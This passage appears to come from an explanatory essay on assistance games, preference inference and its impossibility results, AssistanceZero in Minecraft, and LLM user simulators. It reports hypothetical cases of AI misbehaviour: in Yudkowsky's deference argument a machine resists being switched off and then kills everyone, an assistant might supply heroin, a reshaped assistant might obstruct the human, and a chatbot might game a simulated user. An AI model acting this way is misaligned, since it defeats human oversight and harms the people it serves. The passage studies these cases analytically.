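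The machine could do much better if the designer added short-sightedness to its human model as a possibility, which would turn a goal error into an inference error. Suppose the machine starts with equal probabilities for four combinations, in which she either plans five steps ahead or sees everything, and the far square is worth either 4 or 0. If she goes to the near square on three trips from the original place and to the far square on three trips from the new place, the machine becomes about 96 per cent sure that she is short-sighted and that the far square is worth 4.

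This works only because the machine saw her start from both places. If it had seen her start only from the original place, three of the four combinations would predict her choices equally well, and the far square is worth nothing in two of those three. The machine would end up giving the correct value a probability of one third, and seeing more trips from there would not change that.

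## Behaviour that fits opposite goals equally well

The machine that allowed for a short-sighted human could work out both how far ahead she planned and how much she valued the far square because its designer had given it only two kinds of planning to consider. A designer might instead let the machine consider every kind of planning and learn the human model along with the reward, which would leave nothing in the human model to misspecify.

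*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that such a machine can't find out what she wants, even if it knows what she would do in every situation.

### One chocolate, four explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into two parts. The reward R is what she wants. The *planner* p is whatever turns her wants into behaviour, including all her biases, habits and blind spots. Her policy π lists what she does in every situation, and a planner and reward fit her if

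p(R) = π

The machine sees only π. Suppose that someone always takes the chocolate when a friend offers her chocolate or an apple. At least four pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for chocolate | Reward for apple | What she takes | What the machine should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | chocolate | chocolate |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | chocolate | apple |
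| Indifferent: takes chocolate whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | chocolate | either |
| Weak-willed: takes whatever is sweetest | 0 | 1 | chocolate | apple |

All four predict the chocolate with certainty, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative odds, no matter how many evenings the machine watches. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes the same point about any explanations that predict identical behaviour.

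Noisy choices don't distinguish opposite goals either if the machine's model allows for negative noise levels. Someone for whom chocolate is worth 1 more than an apple chooses the chocolate 73 per cent of the time at a noise level of 1. Someone for whom it is worth 1 less than the apple also chooses it 73 per cent of the time at a noise level of −1, because the probability depends only on the ratio of the reward difference to the noise level.

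The machine maximises its expected reward, so it pursues whichever of R and −R the designer's prior happened to favour, even if only slightly. If the machine gives R a probability of 60 per cent, the expected reward is 0.2 × R, which ranks all actions exactly as R does. At 40 per cent the ranking is reversed. If R and −R are equally likely, the expected reward is zero for every action, and the machine has no reason to prefer any of them.

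### Every reward fits

The basic theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. This is true because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. Watching someone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

Using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the machine does, some reward that fits her behaviour makes its regret at least half of the worst possible. In the example of the chocolate and the apple, if each reward lies between −1 and 1, the worst possible regret is 2. A machine that always brings chocolate risks a regret of 2, while one that tosses a coin risks a regret of 1 on average, and no policy can guarantee less.

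The ambiguities already known in inverse reinforcement learning were milder. Doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, and a machine can remove some other ambiguities by watching a rational person in enough different environments. More environments don't remove the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because the policy π already specifies behaviour in all of them. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be.

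### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right pair

Scientists constantly face many theories that fit the same data, and they prefer the simpler ones. This is Occam's razor, and the obvious hope is that it would discard planners as odd as the anti-rational one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Their argument has three steps:

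1. Take any pair that fits her. Applying the planner to the reward produces her behaviour, so a program for the pair needs only one more short instruction to become a program for her behaviour. Her behaviour is therefore never much more complex than the pair.
2. Given a program for her behaviour, a few more lines turn it into a planner that ignores the reward. A few different lines turn it into a reward of 1 for whatever she would do anyway and 0 for everything else, which a rational planner can then maximise.
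3. These pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits, whatever that is.

According to the second of these constructions, someone who gets drunk and knocks over a dresser wanted to knock over the dresser.

Occam's razor also can't distinguish a planner-reward pair from its opposite. Negating both the right planner and the right reward, whatever they are, gives a pair that produces the same behaviour and is about equally complex. For example, a program that picks the smallest number is as short as one that picks the largest.

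It is less certain that the right pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, but give only informal arguments. To separate what people want from their mistakes, a pair has to describe those mistakes in great detail. In one experiment, people offered different prices for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The right pair would have to capture such differences. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them.

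The conjecture could be wrong. If brains compute behaviour from something like wants, the right pair might be the shortest description of a person. But the result about minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, so a machine that ranks candidates by simplicity would still have the opposite reward among its best candidates.

The choice between R and −R matters because the machine would do opposite things under each. The same kind of ambiguity in physics is harmless for most purposes. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish it from Einstein's theory, but an engineer would build the same satellite under either.

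### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes that the machine has perfect information about the human's policy and environment, which is more than a real machine would have. Its more demanding assumption is that any function from rewards to behaviour counts as a possible planner, including one that no human brain resembles. Avoiding the result requires restricting the planners, the rewards or both.

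The simplicity argument also needs a "reasonable" programming language, in which instructions such as "apply this planner to that reward" are short. Someone could invent a language that writes the right planner-reward pair as a single zero and makes every other pair very long. Defining a reasonable language is an old open problem, but designing one around the right pair would require already knowing that pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that count a program's running time as well as its length, and find the planner that ignores rewards does just as well on those.

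### Looking inside the head

A machine that could read her brain would have more evidence than her behaviour provides, but that evidence might still not settle what she wants. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes a simple agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider presses the switch again, and so on. The agent's program is consistent with three interpretations. The agent may always want to press the first button, and the switch forces it to press the second. It may always want to press the second, and the switch frees it to do so. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys pressing.

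The internal details of an agent's reasoning do sometimes look informative. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a full house in a poker game against Bob, who can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens. She calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he does. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, and calling is sensible under both, so ruling out anti-rational planners wouldn't help identify hers.

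If her brain computed the odds from the cards and ignored Bob's manner, she would seem to want the money. But the parts of a brain aren't labelled as an estimate of the cards or a wish. *Learning human preferences* compares the problem to reading a program whose variable names are random strings. A reader can see which module feeds into which, but has to decide which one to call "preferences". Simplicity again favours degenerate answers, in which one module takes up nearly the whole program and the others only pass information along.

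In practice, most people would find out what Alice wants by watching her play when she can see Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that anyone who infers her goals this way already relies on many assumptions about people.

### Learning biases from demonstrations

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) investigated how few assumptions would be enough. They replaced the hand-written human model with a neural network that takes in an environment and a reward and produces behaviour. Training adjusts the network until its output matches the human's behaviour, and can adjust the guessed rewards in the same way.

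They always assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. They then added one of two further assumptions:

- The machine knows what the person wanted in some tasks. It learns her planner from those, holds the planner fixed and uses it to infer her rewards in the rest.
- The person is close to rational. The researchers first train the network to imitate a perfectly rational planner, then let it adjust the planner and the rewards together to fit her.

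The tests used simulated humans in 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One human was rational, and the others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation in one of two ways. Each also had a noisy version. The score is the share of the possible reward that a perfect planner would earn by using the inferred rewards, averaged over all 12 humans.

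| How the machine modelled the human | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, with neither assumption | 2.6% |

The last row shows the theorem in practice. Together, the network and its guessed rewards fitted the behaviour, but the rewards were useless on their own.

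Either extra assumption was enough to beat both fixed models. However, all five rows used a neural network as the planner, which plans imprecisely. When the human was rational, an exact planner that assumed rationality scored 98.1 per cent, about ten points more than the two learned planners. It also beat them both for every biased human who wasn't noisy, including the short-sighted one (87.5 per cent, against 81.0 and 82.6). It usually did much worse with noisy humans, scoring below 9 per cent for two of them.

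Mistakes matter less in these grids because a machine can earn most of the reward by finding the best square. A short-sighted human who never reaches that square reduces the machine's reward more, as the example with the near and far squares showed. The experiments also didn't involve real people. Shah and colleagues concluded that designers would need a compromise between learning everything from data and using what psychologists already know about biases.

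In an interview with Filan (2020), Rohin Shah said he couldn't formally define what it means to plan "in the same way" in two environments. A planner could behave one way when a ball is on top of a vase and another way when it isn't, and still count as a single planner. The experiments instead relied on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that a person plans the same way across tasks, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

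Knowing what someone wanted in even some tasks is also difficult. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, as some economists do. If a person wants to win at all, two tickets should be worth exactly twice as much to her as one, so the experimenter knows part of her reward function without inferring it. But this assumes that she values chances of winning as expected utility theory requires, and departures from that theory are among the biases a machine would need to learn.

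### How much has to be assumed

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredient *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake that nobody could derive from observation alone. People evidently have some, because they constantly judge what others want and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal ones, with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

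A commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* thinks that natural assumptions are easy to find. That morning the commenter had used a knife to make a sandwich, though they could have stabbed themselves instead. If they were an anti-rational planner, this would imply that they wanted to be stabbed, and if they were an indifferent one, that they didn't care. One ordinary action therefore seems to rule out both. More examples like this would rule out many more bad rewards.

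Armstrong replies that any particular bad reward is easy to reject, but that a vast number of others remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He thinks a designer who excluded them all would in effect have written the right reward by hand. The commenter wasn't persuaded that the designer would have to specify so much.

The sandwich test does depend on an assumption, but a very weak one, that people who don't stab themselves generally don't want to be stabbed. Shah and colleagues' results suggest that a weak assumption can help a lot. Starting from a rational planner raised the average score from 2.6 to 86.4 per cent, although most of the simulated humans were close to rational, and real people may not be. The commenter seems right that ordinary assumptions can exclude the reversed reward. Armstrong's reply is stronger where the remaining explanations are all believable, as with the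 person who loves chocolate and the person who can't resist it.

His post *Normative assumptions* shows how fine these judgements can be. If a buyer pays more for a product after hearing an unrelated high number, almost everyone would call that a bias. If she pays more because the seller complimented her, or less because the seller insulted her, that seems more reasonable, and Armstrong would call it perfectly rational if the exchange is going to be broadcast. In all three cases an outside influence changes what she will pay. The cases differ in whether people think that influence should matter to her.

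Designers could write some of these judgements down. *Learning human preferences* suggests telling the machine that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that a red face and shouting are signs of anger. In the post's optimistic scenario, a few such rules let an algorithm work out the rest of how people understand one another. In the pessimistic one, preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled that an algorithm can't separate them even with a large set of examples. Nobody has established which scenario is closer to the truth.

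### Saying what you want

People can also tell the machine what they want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the difficulty of identifying rewards from demonstrations as a drawback of inverse reinforcement learning, and presents learning from feedback as a way around such problems. Shah told Filan that he wouldn't bet on his own method mattering for the alignment of very advanced AI. He expected a helpful system to read about the task, survey the people affected, describe its plans and ask whether they seemed good. He thought it would get much less than a fifth of its information from watching people do the task.

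Armstrong answers that speech is behaviour too. The policy π includes everything she would say, so the theorem already covers her speech. An anti-rational planner with the reward −R would say "I like chocolate", just as it would take the chocolate. To learn her reward from her words, the machine needs a rule connecting the two, and that rule is itself a normative assumption.

Suppose that on three evenings she eats the chocolate and then says "I shouldn't have". The machine starts with even odds between two hypotheses: that she enjoys chocolate and is glad to have it, and that she would rather have had the apple but couldn't resist. One designer assumes that people usually mean their regrets, so someone who couldn't resist says this 80 per cent of the time and someone who is glad says it 20 per cent of the time. Each remark then multiplies the odds that she wanted the apple by 4, and after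 three evenings they are 64 to 1. Another designer thinks people say it out of politeness, equally often in both cases, so the odds stay even. A third thinks that a little guilt is part of the pleasure and reverses the two percentages, so the odds after three evenings are 64 to 1 that she is glad.

*Normative assumptions* argues that a collection of statements that people had labelled as true or false would not settle the matter, because the labels are themselves human statements about other statements. The post suggests first teaching the machine to recognise the emotions and personal narratives that people consider important, and only then letting it interpret their answers and ask its own questions.

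*How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* applies the argument to assistance games. Armstrong writes that a prior over rewards achieves little until the designer adds a "bridging law" that specifies how the machine should update it. In the original game, the law is that the human knows her reward and is noisily rational. Armstrong warns that a machine with this law might give her heroin, because she would then ask for more and the machine would take the request as proof that she likes it.

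Shah replied in the comments that a machine playing an assistance game optimally wouldn't deliberately rig its own evidence. It treats the human's reward as fixed, so it can't expect to gain by pushing its beliefs towards a reward that is easy to satisfy. But he granted that a machine with a wrong model of her might offer heroin as an honest test, conclude that she loves it and supply more. The harm to her would be much the same as if the machine had rigged the evidence, but the difference matters for diagnosing what went wrong in the machine.

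Recent work hasn't removed the need for such a law. The 2026 system that turned a remark about spilling coffee into a new feature, for example, relied on a language model's common sense to interpret the remark. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone who learns a reward from stated preferences must assume, openly or not, a model of how people form them. If that model describes people poorly, the machine may learn a poor approximation of what they want. The paper tests whether a designer can reduce the mismatch by influencing people to express preferences as the model assumes. Someone must still choose the model, and an answer that fits it better isn't necessarily a better guide to what the person wants.

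### When the machine has seen everything

In the earlier cases, a designer could often help by giving the machine more hypotheses. A machine whose hypotheses included short-sightedness, or an unnoticed pack of peanuts, had some way to detect its mistake. Here, adding planners makes things worse unless the designer also specifies which are more plausible, because each one adds rewards that no behaviour can rule out.

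More evidence can't correct the error, because the theorem assumes the machine has already seen all the behaviour there is. Better reasoning can't either, because a perfect reasoner would still be left with the odds its designer chose. By both checks, a machine that settles on the wrong pair behaves as if it had a goal error.

The usual way of choosing between models, by how well they predict behaviour, can even mislead the designer. Shah and colleagues also rearranged the walls and measured how well each learned planner and reward then predicted the simulated human's moves. For the rational human, the version that started from a rational planner predicted 63.6 per cent of the moves correctly, while the version with neither extra assumption predicted 72.4 per cent. A designer who chose the better predictor would have picked the second version, even though the rewards it inferred were almost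 worthless.

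## A learned prior and a learned human model in Minecraft

In most of the earlier cases, the designer wrote the prior and the human model by hand. Laidlaw and colleagues instead learned the prior from a collection of houses and the human model from recordings of people playing, because their assistance game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many to list. Earlier work had used fewer than 20. The designer's assumptions are still present in those houses and recordings.

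### A house that only one player can see

A person and an assistant build together in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about placing and breaking blocks. The space has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and each is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. The person sees the goal as a transparent blueprint, and the whole blueprint is the reward parameter θ. The assistant sees only the blocks and the person's actions.

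The blueprints come from an older dataset of houses that study participants built however they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank many of the larger houses to fit, and kept some out of training for testing.

The reward for each step is the reduction in edit distance, the smallest number of placements and breakages that would turn the current grid into the goal. A correct action therefore earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts the other way round, which would reward mistakes, but the text makes the intended sign clear.) If the assistant gives a probability of p to a certain block belonging in an empty position, placing it there is worth

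p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

on average. Looking only one step ahead, it should place the block when p is above one half.

### How AssistanceZero works

The standard learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts an assistant's behaviour directly towards whatever earned more reward. Early in training, almost every block the assistant places is wrong, so it learns to place hardly any. The reward is also very noisy because it depends on the human's actions as well as the assistant's.

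AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can calculate exactly where a move leads, but an assistant can't, because the human's next action and the reward for the assistant's own action are unknown. AssistanceZero's network therefore takes the history of the game as input and predicts which block belongs in each position, what the human will do next, which assistant actions look promising, and how much reward is still to come.

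The search uses these predictions as follows:

1. It picks an assistant action to try, favouring those that did well in earlier simulations or look promising to the network, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.
2. It draws a human action from the predicted probabilities.
3. It works out the resulting grid and averages the reward over the predicted blueprints.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history it hasn't explored, where the network supplies new predictions and an estimate of the remaining reward.
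5. It passes the rewards and the estimate back to every action that led there.

After many such simulations, the assistant favours the action that the search tried most often.

The researchers train the network on many games played with a simulated human. They adjust the first prediction to match the true blueprint, which is hidden during play, and the second to match the human's actual move. They train the other two on the search's choices and the rewards that followed. The improved network then plays more games.

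In tests on 1,000 unseen houses, the simulated human working alone took 200 building actions and finished 71 per cent of the house. With AssistanceZero's help, it took 158 building actions and the pair finished 80 per cent of the house, with the assistant contributing 27 percentage points of that total. An assistant trained with PPO, using a network that could remember earlier moves, contributed nothing.

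The best PPO assistant reached its 7 per cent only after Laidlaw and colleagues changed its objective. They rewarded it only for blocks it placed itself and added a term that encouraged correct placement. They warn that such an assistant is no longer solving the assistance game and might stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

### Choosing a simulated human

An assistant needs thousands of games to learn from, so the human in those games has to be a model. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. Two were trained with reinforcement learning to build the house as well as they could. One of these acted with some randomness, much like the noisily rational human of earlier sections. Three others imitated recordings of real people. The last three combined imitation with planning, using piKL, which searches for rewarding actions but favours those a person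 would likely take.

Five people played the 18 recorded games, half of them alone and half with an experienced player as assistant. The table shows four of the models, and the imitators were trained on all 18 games. Prediction error is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to a person's actual move, so lower is better.

| Human model | Prediction error | Built alone after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
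|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking, with randomness (PPO) | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward-seeking, with search (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

Guessing uniformly among the roughly 20,000 possible actions would score about 9.9, so the first model predicted people's actions worse than random guessing. The imitator predicted single moves best but built too slowly, probably because its small mistakes accumulated. Adding planning made the predictions slightly worse but brought the pace close to that of real people.

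The researchers then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others. The assistants trained with piKL humans did best overall, and those trained with the two reward-seeking humans did worst, probably because a simulated human who finishes four fifths of a house in three minutes gives an assistant little chance to learn how to help slower people. As in the teaching experiments, the model that predicted people best did not produce the best assistant.

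Laidlaw and colleagues still had to set by hand the weight that piKL puts on imitation as opposed to reward. In three minutes, the simulated human built 39 per cent of a house at a weight of 10, 26 per cent at 30, and 21 per cent at 50. The researchers chose 30 because it matched real people's pace while still predicting their moves fairly well. The weight plays roughly the same role as the noise level in the kitchen, except that here the designer had recordings to check it against.

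### Sixteen people and the same house five times

For the human study, Laidlaw and colleagues used the AssistanceZero assistant trained with the piKL human model. In simulation, this assistant had reduced the human model's actions from 245 to 179. Sixteen participants each built the same house five times. The first build was for practice, and they did the other four in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate first human players and then a human helper. Nobody told them which assistant they had.

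Participants rated the expert's helpfulness 4.0 on average on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the imitating assistant's 1.7. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were also impressed by how it handled corrections. If it had placed several blocks wrongly and a participant broke one or two, it often broke the others.

This is good evidence that a human model fitted to five people can work for sixteen others, who brought their own habits to the game. It is much weaker evidence about the prior, because the researchers assigned every participant a goal house from the held-out part of the same dataset.

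### Where the designer's choices went

Each part that the kitchen designer wrote by hand has a counterpart in Minecraft.

| Part | In the kitchen | In Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 30 per cent tea, 70 per cent coffee | the houses in the dataset |
| Reward space | tea or coffee, worth 1 or 0 | any arrangement of blocks, scored by edit distance |
| Observation model | both tins are full and she knows which is which | she sees the blueprint and all the blocks |
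| Rationality assumption | softmax choice with a noise level of 1 | piKL, fitted to 18 recorded games |

The learned version is surely closer to real people and real houses than anything a designer could have written down, but it is harder to inspect. Nobody can look up the probability the network assigns to a round tower. The prior is also no longer separate from the rule for updating it, because the network learned from the same training games both what people want to build and how to infer this from their actions.

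### A player who doesn't want a house

Nobody has reported a test with a player who builds something unlike any house in the data, so the analysis below is inferred from the design and uses invented numbers.

Suppose she wants a group of free-standing pillars, which fill 12 of the 48 positions where a house would have a solid wall. She starts two pillars, and the assistant takes them for the ends of a wall. It gives each position between them a 90 per cent chance of needing a block, so it expects to earn 0.8 per placement. If it fills 24 of the 48 positions and a quarter of its blocks belong there, 6 are right and 18 are wrong, so it actually earns −0.5 per placement. She then needs 24 actions to break the 18 wrong blocks and place the 6 that are still missing, twice the 12 she would have needed alone.

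This extra work barely changes the total reward. Apart from discounting, the rewards over a whole game add up to the edit distance at the start minus the edit distance at the end. A wrong block that she later removes subtracts 1 from the total and then adds it back, so the only loss is time.

Her pillars are within the reward space, unlike the noise that the cleaning robot had no way to represent. Any arrangement of blocks is a possible θ, and the network gives every kind of block at least a tiny probability in every position. The error is therefore in the prior. A few vetoes corrected a bad prior in the off-switch game, and an exact Bayesian machine could correct this one from the blocks she breaks. If it gave pillars one chance in a million, and each block she broke was ten times as likely if she wanted pillars than if she wanted a wall, it would reach even odds between the two after six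 broken blocks.

The network might not, because it learned what a broken block means from games about houses, where it usually meant that a wall was too high or needed a window. It may therefore respond to her corrections by leaving a window. It should at least learn about the positions she touches, but she needs help with the others. The unfamiliar shapes could instead make its predictions so uncertain that p falls below one half almost everywhere. It would then mostly stand still, which is a much better failure, but its training doesn't guarantee this.

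Better reasoning during play is unlikely to help her, because the search relies on the same predictions. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the trained assistant did just as well without the search, even with ordinary houses. More evidence helps only as far as the network has learned to generalise from her corrections, so this case falls between an inference error and a goal error. Adding pillars to the training data would probably fix the problem, as moving the coin in a few training levels helped the agent that ran past it.

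The edit distance can cause a clearer goal error. Suppose another player wants an ordinary house but enjoys building and wants to do the interesting parts herself. No blueprint can express that preference. An assistant that inferred her blueprint perfectly would finish the roof as soon as it could, and predicting her moves better would only leave her less to do.

### Learning from the reward itself

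An assistant that could see its reward could discover that filling the gaps was a mistake without a dataset of houses. The assistant does see its reward in the repeated games that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, where the human acts first in each round and her preference may have changed since the last one.

The assistant needs to know only which actions it can take and what reward it received. It needs no prior, reward formula or model of the human. For each action the human might take, it runs a separate learning process that tries different responses and tracks which have recently led to good rewards. If making coffee has worked well after she puts out a mug, it makes coffee when it sees a mug, whatever the mug means to her.

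Her side is much more demanding. After each round she has to work out a good joint plan from all her past preferences, play her half of it, and change the plan rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The assumption about human behaviour is now a condition of the theorem instead of part of the assistant, and few people would meet it exactly.

Even if she does, the guarantee of about 63 per cent (exactly 1 − 1/e) of the best pair's reward holds only in the long run. Halving the average shortfall from that share takes about 16 times as many rounds with the general algorithm, and about four times as many if the two have agreed in advance on a code that lets her announce a change of plan through a string of actions.

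The 63 per cent limit comes from having fewer signals than preferences. Suppose she has three gestures and a hundred moods, and each breakfast suits some of the moods. The assistant can link only one breakfast to each gesture, so the pair must find the three breakfasts that together suit the most moods. This is the maximum coverage problem, and as the numbers of gestures and breakfasts grow, guaranteeing more than 63 per cent of the best answer is NP-hard. For learning over repeated play, the limit holds if randomised algorithms can't quickly solve every problem in NP, as most computer scientists assume.

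The theorem also requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. If preferences can depend on what the pair has done, an adversary who chooses them can defeat any learning method. With three preferences and two signals, the adversary can limit the pair to succeeding in half the rounds on average, while the best fixed pair of policies would have succeeded in at least two thirds. Someone who gets tired of coffee because the assistant keeps making it also violates the assumption, even though they aren't an adversary.

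These results are hard to apply to Minecraft. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the general bound becomes informative after about 256 rounds if each side has two possible actions, but with 20,000 actions each, it would take more than 10³⁴ rounds. The researchers say this dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary, and they leave long interactions under one fixed preference, such as building a house, to later work. The player with the pillars would also have to reveal the reward for every block, and an assistant that already had those rewards would have much less need to guess her blueprint.

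### Assistance games for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues end by sketching how to train a chatbot in the same way. The actions would be messages, and θ would be a task description drawn from a large collection. One language model would simulate the user, and another would judge whether the task was done. Because the judge would see the task description, an assistant that fooled the user would score badly, and one that was unsure of the task would benefit from asking. Everything the designer once wrote by hand would then come from a language model or a collection of tasks.

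*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* presents a version of this that needs no training. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. It simulates the user's answer to a possible question and estimates how much that answer would improve its response. The assistant asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of the question. At each turn the model can also drop interpretations and propose new ones, so an intention missing from the first list can still be considered, provided the model proposes it later.

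In simulated household tasks, this assistant satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, when it had examples of other users. An assistant trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many. In a separate question-answering test, the researchers made the simulated user brush off one question in five with replies such as "Just go with your best guess", which the assistant's user model didn't allow for. The assistant still gave the most accurate answers of the methods compared when its first answer was final. That is encouraging, but a user who brushes off a question only withholds information. The peanut shopper's choices did more damage because they were strong evidence for the wrong conclusion.

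The researchers haven't yet tested the assistant with real users. They did ask people to read recorded conversations and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. People agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how a poor simulated user affects the finished assistant. They trained copies of one small language model against different simulated users and kept everything else the same. The judges that supplied the reward had access to the user's goal, but the assistant didn't. One simulated user was a language model prompted to play a person, which is the usual method. Another was trained on real people's messages to chatbots.

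In comparisons judged by 283 real participants, the assistant trained with the role-player beat the untrained original 51 per cent of the time, which is no detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the learned user won 58 per cent. The first assistant had earned higher rewards during training, but its partner was more predictable and cooperative than real users are. It also did badly when paired with the learned user, while the second assistant did well with role-players that weren't used in its training. Similarly, in Minecraft, the assistants trained with unrealistic human models did worst with the other human models.

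The difference between the two assistants was largest in creative writing, role play and editing, and the researchers detected none in mathematics or coding. That makes sense, because the answer to a mathematics problem doesn't depend on who asks. A wrong human model does most harm where the assistant has to find out what a particular person wants, and language models are still poor at that. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, took fully specified tasks in shopping, coding and professional work and made the requests vague. On average, models recovered the intended task only 22 to 32 per cent of the time, and they often failed because they acted too early. Further training helped, but people were still better at resolving the uncertainty.

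The assistant trained with the role-player had already stopped gaining reward, so more of these conversations would probably not have helped. Replacing the role-player with a larger, more capable model didn't help either. Both checks, applied to training, make the result look like a goal error, because the assistant had become better at pleasing a simulated user rather than real people. Real people's messages improved the target, and Suh and colleagues found that a larger simulated user did help once it had learned from those messages.

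## The same error described as a false belief and as a wrong goal

The chatbot that trained with a role-playing language model became good at pleasing the wrong kind of user. Looking at the same conversations, one engineer might say that it has a false belief about people, and another that it has learned the wrong goal. The choice of words matters because people usually expect evidence to correct a false belief, but expect a machine with a wrong goal to defend that goal. Critics of assistance games tend to talk about goals, and defenders about beliefs.

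### When the machine has nothing left to learn

The critics' best-known argument, the problem of fully updated deference, comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post, explains it with a machine that assigns equal probability to people wanting blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The machine starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch.

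The machine concludes that people don't want blue paperclips, but it can't choose between the other two. Suppose, for illustration, that the right product is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so a guess is worth 0.5 on average. If people would achieve 0.6 by themselves after switching the machine off, it should let them switch it off. With more possibilities, a guess is worth less, so the machine has more reason to defer.

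Yudkowsky argues that the machine can also stay on, find out which product people want, and then make it. If finding out reduces the value by 0.1, this option is worth 0.9, so the machine resists the off switch. It does so despite its uncertainty because it expects to learn the answer later.

If people do want red paperclips, they get 0.9 instead of 0.6 and are better off. The error does harm if they want something that isn't on the list. The machine in the post asks people for their favourite colour, hears that it is red, kills everyone and fills the universe with red paperclips. It asked in order to learn what they wanted, and it reasoned correctly from the answer. Once it has learned all it can, it maximises a fixed average over its remaining hypotheses, just as a machine with a hand-written reward function maximises that function. On this view, the designer chose the target when she chose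 the prior and the rule for updating it, and the evidence determined only the colour.

The post also includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, whose research centre promotes assistance games. Russell objected that a machine could become certain of something so bad only if its designer had given every better possibility a probability of zero. He added that a prior that leaves out the true reward might still be good enough if it includes one that is 0.1 per cent different, because people would get at least 99.9 per cent of the possible value, which is probably far more than they could achieve alone. Yudkowsky replied that under any learning rule anyone knows how to state, the machine would stop finding evidence worth collecting while its average over possible rewards was still far from human values.

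Neither Russell nor Yudkowsky proved his side. Russell's 99.9 per cent measures closeness by what people end up getting, which a designer can't check in advance. A human model can be close to the truth by other measures and still produce a bad target, as the discount factor that was off by 0.01 did. But Yudkowsky's claim covers every rule anyone could write down today, and he supports it mainly by offering to find the flaw in any rule someone proposes. According to the post, the crux is whether a machine can end up with a wrong model of human utility that can't be corrected.

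### What accurate predictions leave open

Steinhardt and Evans, writing about inverse reinforcement learning, explain how that could happen even with plenty of data. Records of behaviour contain actions but not values, so an algorithm that learns to predict the actions is not separately corrected when it gets the values wrong.

In one of their examples, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks correctly predicts what she does on 99 of the days. A model that includes her plan could predict all 100, but a few small errors would bring it below 99. A badly wrong reward can therefore fit her behavior better than a slightly flawed version of the right explanation. A machine that adopted that reward might try to help her by finding her more boring tasks.

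An obvious objection is that the right explanation should also predict details, such as what a student reads just before an exam. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable, but warn that simpler models have sometimes made better predictions. For years, the models that best predicted the next word in a text represented language as little more than a chain of words, although linguists describe sentences as trees.

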